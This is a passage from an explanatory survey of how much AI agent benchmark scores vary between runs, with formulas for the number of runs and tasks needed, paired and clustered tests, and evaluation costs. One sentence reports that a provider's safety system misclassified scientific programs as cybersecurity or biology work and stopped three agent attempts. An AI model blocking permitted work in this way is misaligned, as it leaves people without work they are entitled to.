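| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 13% | 77.3% | 0.496 | 18% |

GPT-4o was most repeatable on level 3, where two attempts agreed 91 percent of the time, nearly always because both were wrong. The ICC is low there because the model fails almost all the questions, so its success rate hardly varies from one question to another. GPT-5's attempts disagree more as the questions get harder, as one would expect. Instability seems to be greatest on tasks that a model can sometimes solve, and those tasks differ between models.

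This also weakens Mustahsan and colleagues' advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises as well. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower ICC. The small sample of 50 questions and the overlapping confidence intervals are good reasons to be careful about that gain, but a low ICC is not, since adding some very easy and very hard questions would raise the ICC without any change in the agent.

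Some of the disagreements come from outside the models. The test counted any attempt over 120 seconds as wrong, live search results can differ between attempts, and the language model that graded the answers was not checked for consistency.

### One early slip on a long task

An agent's score on a single business-software task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench* has 106 tasks, most of which need more than a hundred steps across several applications, and gives partial credit for checkpoints. On one task, which involved handling a personnel complaint across several programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts from identical starting states. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score by about 8 points. But scores don't always vary. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times on the expense-reimbursement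 task where another model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.10.

Another task shows how a small choice can lose an agent many points. Claude Opus 4.6 had to enter a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the contact person's name, and the program created a customer record for that person. The agent then attached the invoices, the payment and the other entries to that record, and a later balance report looked right. The checks searched for the company and found nothing. The wrong record itself lost only 1 point out of 33, but the checks that depended on it brought the total loss to 10.

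The paper also includes a simple calculation. If an agent passes each of a task's $N$ checkpoints independently with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^N$. With $p$ = 0.95 and twelve checkpoints, it would succeed only 54 percent of the time. The customer record shows that real checkpoints are not independent, because one error can cause several to fail, so partial scores vary more than the calculation suggests. Both cases were selected as illustrations, and they do not show how often such swings occur.

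### When a ranking survives a repeat

Leaderboard readers care more about how agents rank than about their exact scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, tested how stable such a ranking is. Their 32 tasks ask an agent to make a scientific program run faster without changing its results. The score is the share of running time saved, so a correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50 percent. A program with wrong results scores zero. Eight agents each did every task three times on the first version of the benchmark.

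| Agent's model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 3.1 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 0.6 |

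The same agents came first, second and last in every round. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order, giving a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.79 to 0.86. An agent's score on a single task typically varied by 7 to 13 points, but much of that variation cancelled out over 32 tasks.

The overall order held because the agents' average scores were far apart. The top and bottom agents differed by more than 20 points, and the only agents that swapped places had averages within 3 points of each other. This result therefore doesn't support a ranking whose leaders are one point apart.

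Unlike the other studies, Liu and colleagues separated the agent's variation from the grader's. They took finished programs from two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview, and graded each program twice more without running the agent again. The score of these unchanged programs still had a spread of about 1.5 points. Most programs ran at a stable speed, but 10 of the 173 passed the correctness check in one grading and failed it in the other. Seven of those had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run in one of the gradings. Three fresh runs of each agent had a larger spread, 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. Based on these figures, grading noise makes up about a third of the variance for GPT-6 Astra, but with only three runs, the confidence interval covers almost the whole possible range.

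The second version of the benchmark ranks 16 agents on one run each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 67.4 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 49.2. To judge which differences might be due to the choice of tasks, the team drew 10,000 new sets of 32 from the same tasks. Only 64 of the 120 pairs of agents differed clearly. Among the agents ranked below the two Claude agents, no agent differed clearly from the next one down. This method leaves out variation between runs, so 64 is probably too high.

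### Reliability beyond the score

Repeated attempts can also show whether an agent works the same way each time and whether it can detect its own failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, using categories taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to certify that a system is safe.

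| Dimension | Metrics | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Five attempts at each task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's stated confidence after each task, compared with the result |
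| Safety | Compliance, severity of violations | A language model checked the record for broken rules |

Calibration means that an agent succeeds in 80 percent of the cases where it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a successful attempt got a higher confidence rating than a failed one. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between confidence and result. The overall reliability score is the mean of the first three dimensions. Safety is scored separately because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless attempts.

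The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on the airline tasks of tau-bench. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, those in which an earlier check had found no errors. Accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, while reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the project's public dashboard, reports the same results.

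Calibration and safety improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency stayed low. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The GPT-4o results on GAIA's hardest level suggest another explanation, which is that a weak model can be very consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. Both explanations could be true, and the data published so far don't distinguish between them.

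In one robustness test, each tool call had a 20 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout. In another, the team changed names and data formats in the tools. Most models came close to the maximum score on both. Rephrasing the instructions lowered scores more, a pattern the paper calls counterintuitive. GPT-4o wrote five versions of every task with the same meaning, and some models lost much more accuracy than others. However, the disturbances were mild, and capping the score at 1 distorts small effects. Chance can push accuracy under disturbance above or below the normal level, but the score counts only the losses, so an agent unaffected by wording can still score slightly below 1. With 26 airline tasks, a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy.

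A well-known finding is that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary their order. Agents scored substantially higher on the similarity of their mix of actions than on the similarity of the order. For example, suppose an agent searches, opens a file, edits and tests in one run, and searches, edits, opens a file and tests in another. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements out of four steps, so the order scores 0.5.

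Part of this result follows from the paper's formulas. The order score can never exceed the mix score for any pair of attempts, because any difference in the mix lowers the order score by at least as much as it lowers the mix score. Only the size of the gap is informative. The categories are also broad, so two attempts that each run three searches count as alike even if they search for different things. The result is still useful for auditing an agent, because it shows that knowing which kinds of action the agent normally takes is not enough to predict when it will take them.

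### A corrected formula

The metric for consistent outcomes has changed since the first version of the paper. Let $K$ be the number of attempts at a task and $\hat p$ the share that succeeded. As of March 2026, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* defined a task's consistency, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

$$C = 1 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

with negative values set to 0. Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the sample variance of the results. The page describes $C$ as a sliding scale on which 0 stands for maximum variation. But when every result is either 0 or 1, the sample variance is always

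$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

so the fraction equals $K/(K-1)$ whatever the agent did. With five attempts it is 1.25, and $C$ is −0.25, which becomes 0. A task with four successes out of five thus gets the same score as a task with two. Only tasks on which all attempts agree score 1, and the average over tasks is simply the share of unanimous tasks, or 1 − (pass@$K$ − pass^$K$). That is a reasonable thing to know, but it isn't what the page says the metric measures.

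The ICML version of the paper corrects the formula to $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ and credits four readers in its acknowledgements with spotting the mistake. A task still scores 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 when one or four runs succeed, and 0.04 when two or three do. On the 32 test points of AgentLens, the old formula would give 0.50 and the new one gives 0.59. The correction did not change the paper's conclusion that reliability lagged behind accuracy, which an earlier version with 14 models had also reached.

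The new formula overstates consistency when there are few attempts. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but with five attempts it scores 0.2 on average, because the attempts rarely split evenly. The score also depends on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. An agent that solves 90 percent of attempts overall can't score below 0.64, while one that solves half of them can score 0. When a model becomes more accurate, part of the change in its consistency score therefore comes from the formula itself, so the slow progress over 24 months is hard to interpret without the accuracy figures.

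Rabanser and colleagues answer a broader form of this objection, that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from that. Of two agents with 90 percent accuracy, one may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, which a firm can learn to route to a person, while the other fails on a different tenth each day. They also concede that consistency is not always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas five times would like five different answers.

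### Everything else held still

Repeated runs keep the model, scaffold, tasks and grader the same, so their spread is best read as a lower limit on how far two laboratories' results might differ. AgentLens gives some indication of how much this leaves out. GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on the quality index on the team's own machines, with a spread of 0.9. The same model in the same scaffold scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, although its pass rate on the automatic checks rose from 72.5 to 80.6 percent. Podivilov and colleagues report no repeated runs for the OpenRouter version, but the quality gap is about seven times the spread, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain all of it.

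Decisions about what counts as a result can matter as much. In Accelerate Bench, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts because it misclassified the scientific programs as cybersecurity or biology work. Liu and colleagues scored those attempts as failures, which gives an overall score of 59.4 percent. The agent scored 65.6 percent on the other 29 tasks. Repeating the test would not show which score to use.

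The best measurements also come from models well behind the current ones. All three models in the 60,000 attempts have public weights, and the strongest combination solved under two thirds of a benchmark that newer models have largely mastered. Rabanser and colleagues tested stronger models, but with one scaffold per benchmark and at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. The 2.5-point estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from three runs of 32 tasks. A better agent might vary less because it consistently solves more of its tasks, or about as much because people give it harder ones.

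Both scaffolds used by Bjarnason and colleagues kept the whole conversation in the model's context. Where a scaffold summarises long conversations instead, the summary can also differ from run to run. The team left the effect of this on the spread of results to future work.

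## Statistical theory: how many runs a claim needs and what they cost

Suppose a team changes its agent's scaffold and the score rises by two points. Whether this shows that the change helped depends on how much scores vary between runs, how many runs the team did, and exactly what it wants to claim. A few formulas give the number of runs needed for a given claim and amount of variation, and multiplying that number by the price of a run gives the cost.

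### Chance within tasks and the choice of tasks

An agent's score depends on chance in two ways. First, the agent solves some tasks only some of the time, and averaging over more runs reduces the effect of this variation. Second, the tasks are a sample. Another 500 bug reports from similar projects might have been a little easier, and only adding tasks, rather than repeating the same ones, reduces this uncertainty.

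Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the mathematics for language-model tests. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the agent solves task $i$. The variance between tasks, $\sigma_b^2$, is the variance of the $p_i$. The variance within tasks, $\sigma_w^2$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With $N$ tasks and $n$ full runs, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nN}$$

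Its square root is the standard error. The run-to-run spread comes from the within-task part alone:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_w^2/N}$$

A hypothetical agent never solves 200 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, always solves 100, and solves each of the other 200 half the time, so its expected score is 40 percent. Only the 200 uncertain tasks vary from run to run, with a variance of 0.25 each. The average within-task variance $\sigma_w^2$ is therefore 200 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.10, and the standard deviation of the score across runs is $\sqrt{0.10/500}$, or 1.41 points, close to the median of 1.5 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The variance between tasks is the average of $p_i^2$ minus the square of the average $p_i$, or 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. The two variances sum to 0.24, so a single run has a total standard error of $\sqrt{0.24/500}$, or 2.19 points.

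| Full runs averaged | Error from chance within tasks | Error from the choice of tasks | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.67 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.69 |

If the claim is about tasks of this kind in general, repeated runs on the same tasks soon stop helping. One run on 1,000 tasks would have a standard error of 1.55 points, lower than any number of runs on 500 tasks could achieve. Using fewer tasks to allow more repeats increases the error. With 500 attempts spread over 50 tasks, ten each, the standard error is 5.5 points.

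The claim might instead be about these 500 tasks only. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only performance on that list matters. Most readers of a coding benchmark want to know about coding in general, so Wang objects to error bars that cover only repeated runs, such as Terminal-Bench's. Benchmark developers use the tasks that are available, which Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calls a "convenience sample", but even the total standard error assumes that they drew the tasks at random from a larger population. It therefore does not cover the difference between a benchmark and one company's own code.

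Counting every attempt as a separate observation gives the wrong answer for both kinds of claim. Mustahsan and colleagues present a formula that does this, although they warn against pooling attempts this way later in the same paper. For ten runs of the invented agent, the formula gives 0.69 points, but the correct figure is 0.45 for these 500 tasks and 1.73 for such tasks in general.

Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. If temperature 0 made the invented agent fully deterministic, each uncertain task would either always succeed or always fail. With 100 of each, the score wouldn't vary between runs, but all the variance would lie between tasks, and the standard error would stay at 2.19 points however often the team repeated the test. Miller advises against changing the temperature for this purpose, partly for this reason and partly because it can change the average score.

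### Consistency measures from the same numbers

In this notation, the intraclass correlation is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

For the invented agent it is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58. To estimate it, the researcher has to subtract $\sigma_w^2/T$ from the observed variance between tasks, because luck in each task's average over $T$ attempts inflates that variance by this amount.

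Mustahsan and colleagues do not subtract it, which affects their advice on how many attempts to make. Their ICC falls as attempts accumulate. For GPT-5 on GAIA's easiest level, it was 0.797 with two attempts per question and 0.774 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and recommend 8 to 16 attempts on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex ones, by which point the ICC settles. But omitting the correction would by itself raise the two-attempt value to 0.796, which accounts for nearly all of the fall. With the correction, an estimate from a few attempts per question would be noisier but not systematically too high.

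If the success chances are known, pass@k and pass^k are simple averages over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^k$$

Five attempts at an uncertain task all fail with probability 1/32, and all succeed with the same probability. The invented agent's pass@5 is therefore (100 + 200 × 31/32)/500, or 58.75 percent, and its pass^5 is (100 + 200/32)/500, or 21.25 percent. The 37.5-point gap is almost the same as the 37.4 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym.

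In practice, the true chances of success are unknown, and using observed success rates in these formulas introduces a bias. With ten attempts per task, this would overstate the invented agent's pass^5 by 1.4 points on average. Bjarnason and colleagues avoid this bias by using estimators with binomial coefficients.

### From a spread to a number of runs

Suppose a team runs two agents $n$ times each on the same tasks, and both have a run-to-run spread of $\sigma$. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80 percent of experiments, the true difference $\delta$ must be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

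$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With the invented agent's spread of 1.41 points, detecting a true difference of 2 points takes 8 runs of each agent. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 32, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Bjarnason and colleagues derive the same formula and apply it to the lowest, median and highest spreads in their experiment. The table shows their figures alongside those for the invented agent.

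| True difference | Spread 0.7 | Spread 1.41 (invented agent) | Spread 1.5 | Spread 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 32 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers are slightly too low because they treat the spread as already known. Estimating it from the same runs takes about one more run per agent. A team with only one run of each agent can't estimate the spread and has to use a figure from elsewhere. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Eleven of Bjarnason and colleagues' twelve sets of ten runs passed a test for normality, though the test is weak at detecting departures from it with only ten values.

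By the same arithmetic, if one agent is truly 2 points better and both agents' scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 points across runs, comparing one run of each will show a significant difference only 17 percent of the time. The worse agent will score higher 16 percent of the time. A gap must exceed 3.9 points to be significant, so a team that does detect the improvement this way will report a gap at least 1.9 times its true size.

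On smaller benchmarks, each run is cheaper but scores have a larger spread between runs. With the same mix of tasks, a 50-task benchmark has a spread of 4.5 points and needs 79 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference. The total is about 4,000 attempts per agent on either the smaller or the larger benchmark, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 16,000.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

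The formula for $n$ is enough for a claim about the benchmark's own tasks. A claim about such tasks in general must also allow for the choice of tasks, but less so when both agents attempt the same ones. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out if the researcher compares the agents task by task. This is *pairing*. With $n$ runs of agents A and B, the standard error of the difference is

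$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_{w,A}^2/n + \sigma_{w,B}^2/n}{N}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' chances of success. If one agent is better by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ is zero and only the run-to-run noise remains.

How much pairing helps depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose the invented agent has two rivals that each score 42 percent. The first is a tuned version that solves the 200 uncertain tasks 55 percent of the time instead of 50 and is otherwise identical. The second is built on another model, and it always solves 60 tasks that the original never solves but never solves 50 that the original always solves. The table gives the standard error of each rival's 2-point lead over the original, for a claim about such tasks in general.

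| Rival | One run each, unpaired | One run each, paired | Eight runs each, paired | Unlimited runs, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned version | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Replacement | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Eight runs of each version are enough to show that the tuned version is better on tasks of this kind, but only that the replacement is better on these 500 tasks. To show that the replacement is 2 points better in general, a team would need about 4,300 tasks, even with unlimited runs. Repeating runs is therefore most useful for testing small changes to one agent, while adding tasks is most useful for comparing different models.

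Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, variation between runs usually adds more noise than the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang followed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Their scores did not differ meaningfully in an unpaired analysis. Pairing put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

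Readers who have only two published scores can't pair the results by task, because they don't know which tasks each agent solved. Wang's rule of thumb for them is that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error for one run of each model is about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$, where $s$ is one model's score and $N$ is the number of tasks. At a score of 40 percent on 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points, so two agents need to be about 4.3 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

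With one run of each agent and the results for every task, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the agents disagree. If B alone solves $n_{01}$ tasks and A alone solves $n_{10}$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01}-n_{10}|-1)^2}{n_{01}+n_{10}}$$

and it must exceed 3.84 for significance at 5 percent. Suppose B alone solves 60 of 500 tasks and A alone solves 50. B leads by 2 points, but the statistic is only 81/110, or 0.74. With 110 disagreements, B would need to win at least 66 of them, a lead of 4.4 points.

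### Related tasks and repeated testing

Tasks from the same source tend to be easy or hard together, so 500 tasks can hold less information than 500 independent ones. Miller corrects for this with a *clustered* standard error, which treats each group of tasks as a unit:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

To get $D_c$, the researcher subtracts the average score from the score on each task in group $c$ and adds up the results. If the tasks in a group are easy or hard together, these differences accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Agent benchmarks also have groups. For example, the tasks in SWE-bench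 Verified come from only a dozen Python projects. If the invented agent's 500 tasks came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the standard error of one run would rise from 2.2 to 3.0 points.

Comparing many agents creates false discoveries. The 16 agents in the second version of Accelerate Bench form 120 pairs, and if all 16 were equally good, a 5 percent threshold would flag about six pairs as different. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With the threshold divided by 120, detecting a 2-point difference would take 20 runs of the invented agent instead of 8.

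Developers have the same problem when they try many changes and keep the best. If a team tests twenty changes that have no effect on the invented agent, with one run each, the best will score, on average, 2.6 points above the agent's true level. Testing only the winner again with a fresh set of runs would reveal this at little extra cost.

Free software handles all these corrections. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for paired, clustered and multiple comparisons, and notes that "every routine it implements is decades old". Even so, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* finds that adoption is uneven.

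### Small benchmarks and Bayesian methods

Most of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many results follow a normal distribution. With few tasks, the formulas can be badly wrong. If an agent solves all 20 tasks of a small benchmark, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the agent could never fail. *When Not to Rely on the Central Limit Theorem in LLM Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper cited by Mustahsan and colleagues, warns that confidence intervals based on the theorem are too narrow on small benchmarks.

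Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible success rates and update it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible at first, 20 successes in 20 tasks leave a 95 percent chance that the true rate is above 87 percent. With so little data, the starting assumption strongly affects the result, so the researcher has to state it.

Bayesian models can also combine incomplete results from many benchmarks. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched its Capabilities Index to a Bayesian model that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

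Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, built such a model for 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks. They wanted to know how reliably a leaderboard ranks models, as opposed to complete agents. With $N$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, they define the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking as

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/N + \sigma_{MS}^2/S + \sigma_e^2/(NS)}$$

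$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ does the same for scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. $R$ is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and their average scores over all such tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except $\sigma_{MS}^2/S$. Most of these benchmarks had two or three scaffolds, and even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability by at most about 0.10.

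Hardy and colleagues ranked complete agents with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but models with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Few agents attempted the same task twice, so in both cases the statistical model can't separate chance variation between runs from the effect of combining a particular model, scaffold and task. It includes both in $\sigma_e^2$.

### The price of a full run

The most detailed public cost records come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues presented in October 2025. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their evaluation harness accepts any agent with a simple Python interface, spreads the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines, and logs every model call and its cost. The harness cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours but did not reduce the fees. The 21,730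 attempts cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. The average cost of an evaluation across models ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to over $450 on Online Mind2Web. The team left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it would have cost about $20,000.

According to Ndzomga, HAL ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Repeating the whole project ten times would have cost about $400,000, and repeating it 32 times about $1.28 million.

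*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent prices, collected in June 2026 from a leaderboard that runs every model in the OpenHands scaffold. The table shows the price of one full run multiplied by ten and by 32. Comparing two agents costs about twice as much.

| Benchmark and model | One full run | Ten runs | 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, HAL average | $13 | $130 | $416 |
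| Online Mind2Web, HAL average | over $450 | over $4,500 | over $14,400 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 5 | $715 | $7,150 | $22,880 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $935 | $9,350 | $29,920 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | $122 | $1,220 | $3,904 |
| GAIA, Claude 5 | $1,305 | $13,050 | $41,760 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, Claude 5 | $2,270 | $22,700 | $72,640 |

Longer tasks use far more tokens. Terminal-Bench's August 2026 release notes for version 4.0, which gives agents up to eight hours per task, report that one leaderboard run used 6.5 billion tokens with Claude Opus 5 and 21.6 billion with Claude Sonnet 5. All of HAL's attempts together used about 2.5 billion. The notes give no prices, but at an assumed average of $1 per million tokens, the Opus run would cost $6,500 and the Sonnet run $21,600. Ten repeats would cost $65,000 with Opus and $216,000 with Sonnet, and 32 repeats would cost $208,000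 and $691,000. These runs probably include some repetition already, since the previous leaderboard gave every agent five attempts at each task.

A new benchmark version can also force everyone to pay for new runs. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the time and memory limits. Under the project's numbering system, earlier attempts no longer count after such a change, and the agents must run again.

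### Falling prices and longer tasks

Repeated runs may soon be much cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 32 runs of SWE-bench Verified that cost $22,880 with Claude 5 would cost about $1,760 a year later with another model of equal ability. Estimates vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from a threefold yearly fall in the cost of solving competition mathematics problems to a thousandfold fall in token prices at some levels of performance.

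But the saving comes largely from switching to newer, more efficient models. A team that wants to reproduce a published result needs the original model, whose price may fall much less or not at all, though Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80 percent after its release. Researchers also mostly want to test the newest agents on tasks that are still hard, which tend to be longer. The median GAIA evaluation on HAL cost $140. In June 2026 the three models that Shi and colleagues list cost $122, $297 and $1,305 on the same benchmark, in a different scaffold. So although a fixed budget buys more repeats of last year's experiment over time, it doesn't necessarily buy more repeats of a current one.

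### Cheaper ways to evaluate

Ndzomga's method skips tasks that distinguish poorly between agents. Using past results from HAL and Terminal-Bench, it keeps only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks on seven benchmarks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.98, while it fell as low as 0.54 for random subsets of the same size on Online Mind2Web. The method preserves rankings much better than scores. It doesn't work on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fall in the range, and it first needs full results from at least five to ten agents.

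Suppose the filter kept only the invented agent's 200 uncertain tasks. The tuned version's advantage on them would be 5 points instead of 2, and the noise would grow in the same proportion, so eight runs would still be enough, at 40 percent of the cost. But the replacement scores the same as the original on those 200 tasks, so the team would miss the 60 new tasks it can solve. Ndzomga therefore recommends a full run whenever capability jumps.

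Pooling benchmarks can also reduce the cost of ranking models across many kinds of task. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, and they estimate cost savings of up to 83 percent. Pooling does not help with a claim about one particular benchmark.

Shi and colleagues keep all the tasks but stop attempts early. In one example, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing it. They trained two classifiers on more than 21,000 past attempts, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and end an attempt as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, this stopped about 35 percent of attempts early and saved 26 percent of steps and about 30 percent of tokens. The predictions were correct 95 percent of the time.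 The ranking of 16 agents barely changed, but their scores moved by 1.1 points on average. The method is therefore unsuitable for detecting a 1-point difference, because the classifiers may make the same mistakes in every run, and repeating runs would not average those out.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) estimates a new agent's full benchmark score by running it on only a small subset of tasks. A language model summarises how earlier agents approached each task, and a statistical model learns from the summaries and results to make the estimate. As with early stopping, the estimate relies on new agents behaving somewhat like old ones.

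Attempts can also share their beginnings. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) stores an agent's conversation with a simulated user partway through and continues it in several directions. This saved about 1,360 tokens per conversation, nearly a quarter of the average, before the method's own overhead. In the same study, independent conversations had only about 0.5 percent of their tokens in an identical opening. The branches aren't independent runs. If the agent makes a mistake before the branching point, every branch inherits it, so ten branches carry less information than ten fresh attempts and the formula for $n$ does not apply.

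*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) avoids running the environment altogether. It feeds agents the same recorded trajectories and calculates how likely each agent would have been to take each recorded action. This takes little compute and shows how similar two agents are, but not how many tasks either would solve. The recordings are also limited in number and may contain situations that a given agent would never get into.

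### Who can still afford to repeat

Small teams can afford proper replication if they use open models of moderate size. With some help from Sweden's national supercomputing service, Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview for a total of 80 full runs, which took about 3,500 GPU hours, or 44 per run. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each run would cost $88, and 32 runs each of two agents would cost about $5,600. The same comparison with Claude 5 would cost about $46,000. The team accepts that cost is a valid concern for academic groups like theirs, but argues that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

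The companies that make the newest hosted models often fund tests of them. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs. Foundations and Princeton University funded HAL, but OpenAI provided credits for testing its own models. Such support gives companies some influence over which agents outsiders can test often enough to check a claim, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

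A university group with $5,000 and no sponsor could afford three runs of each of two Claude 5 agents on SWE-bench Verified. If the agents' scores varied between runs as much as the invented agent's, the group could reliably detect a difference of 3.2 points between them on those 500 tasks.

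## Experiments that change one part of the test setup

The formulas for the number of runs assume that everything around the agent stays the same, but two laboratories rarely have identical setups. To find out how much one difference affects the scores, researchers change only that part of the setup and compare the results. In 2025 and 2026 they did this with the test machine's memory, the time limit, the scaffold, the grader and the simulated customer.

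### Memory and processors

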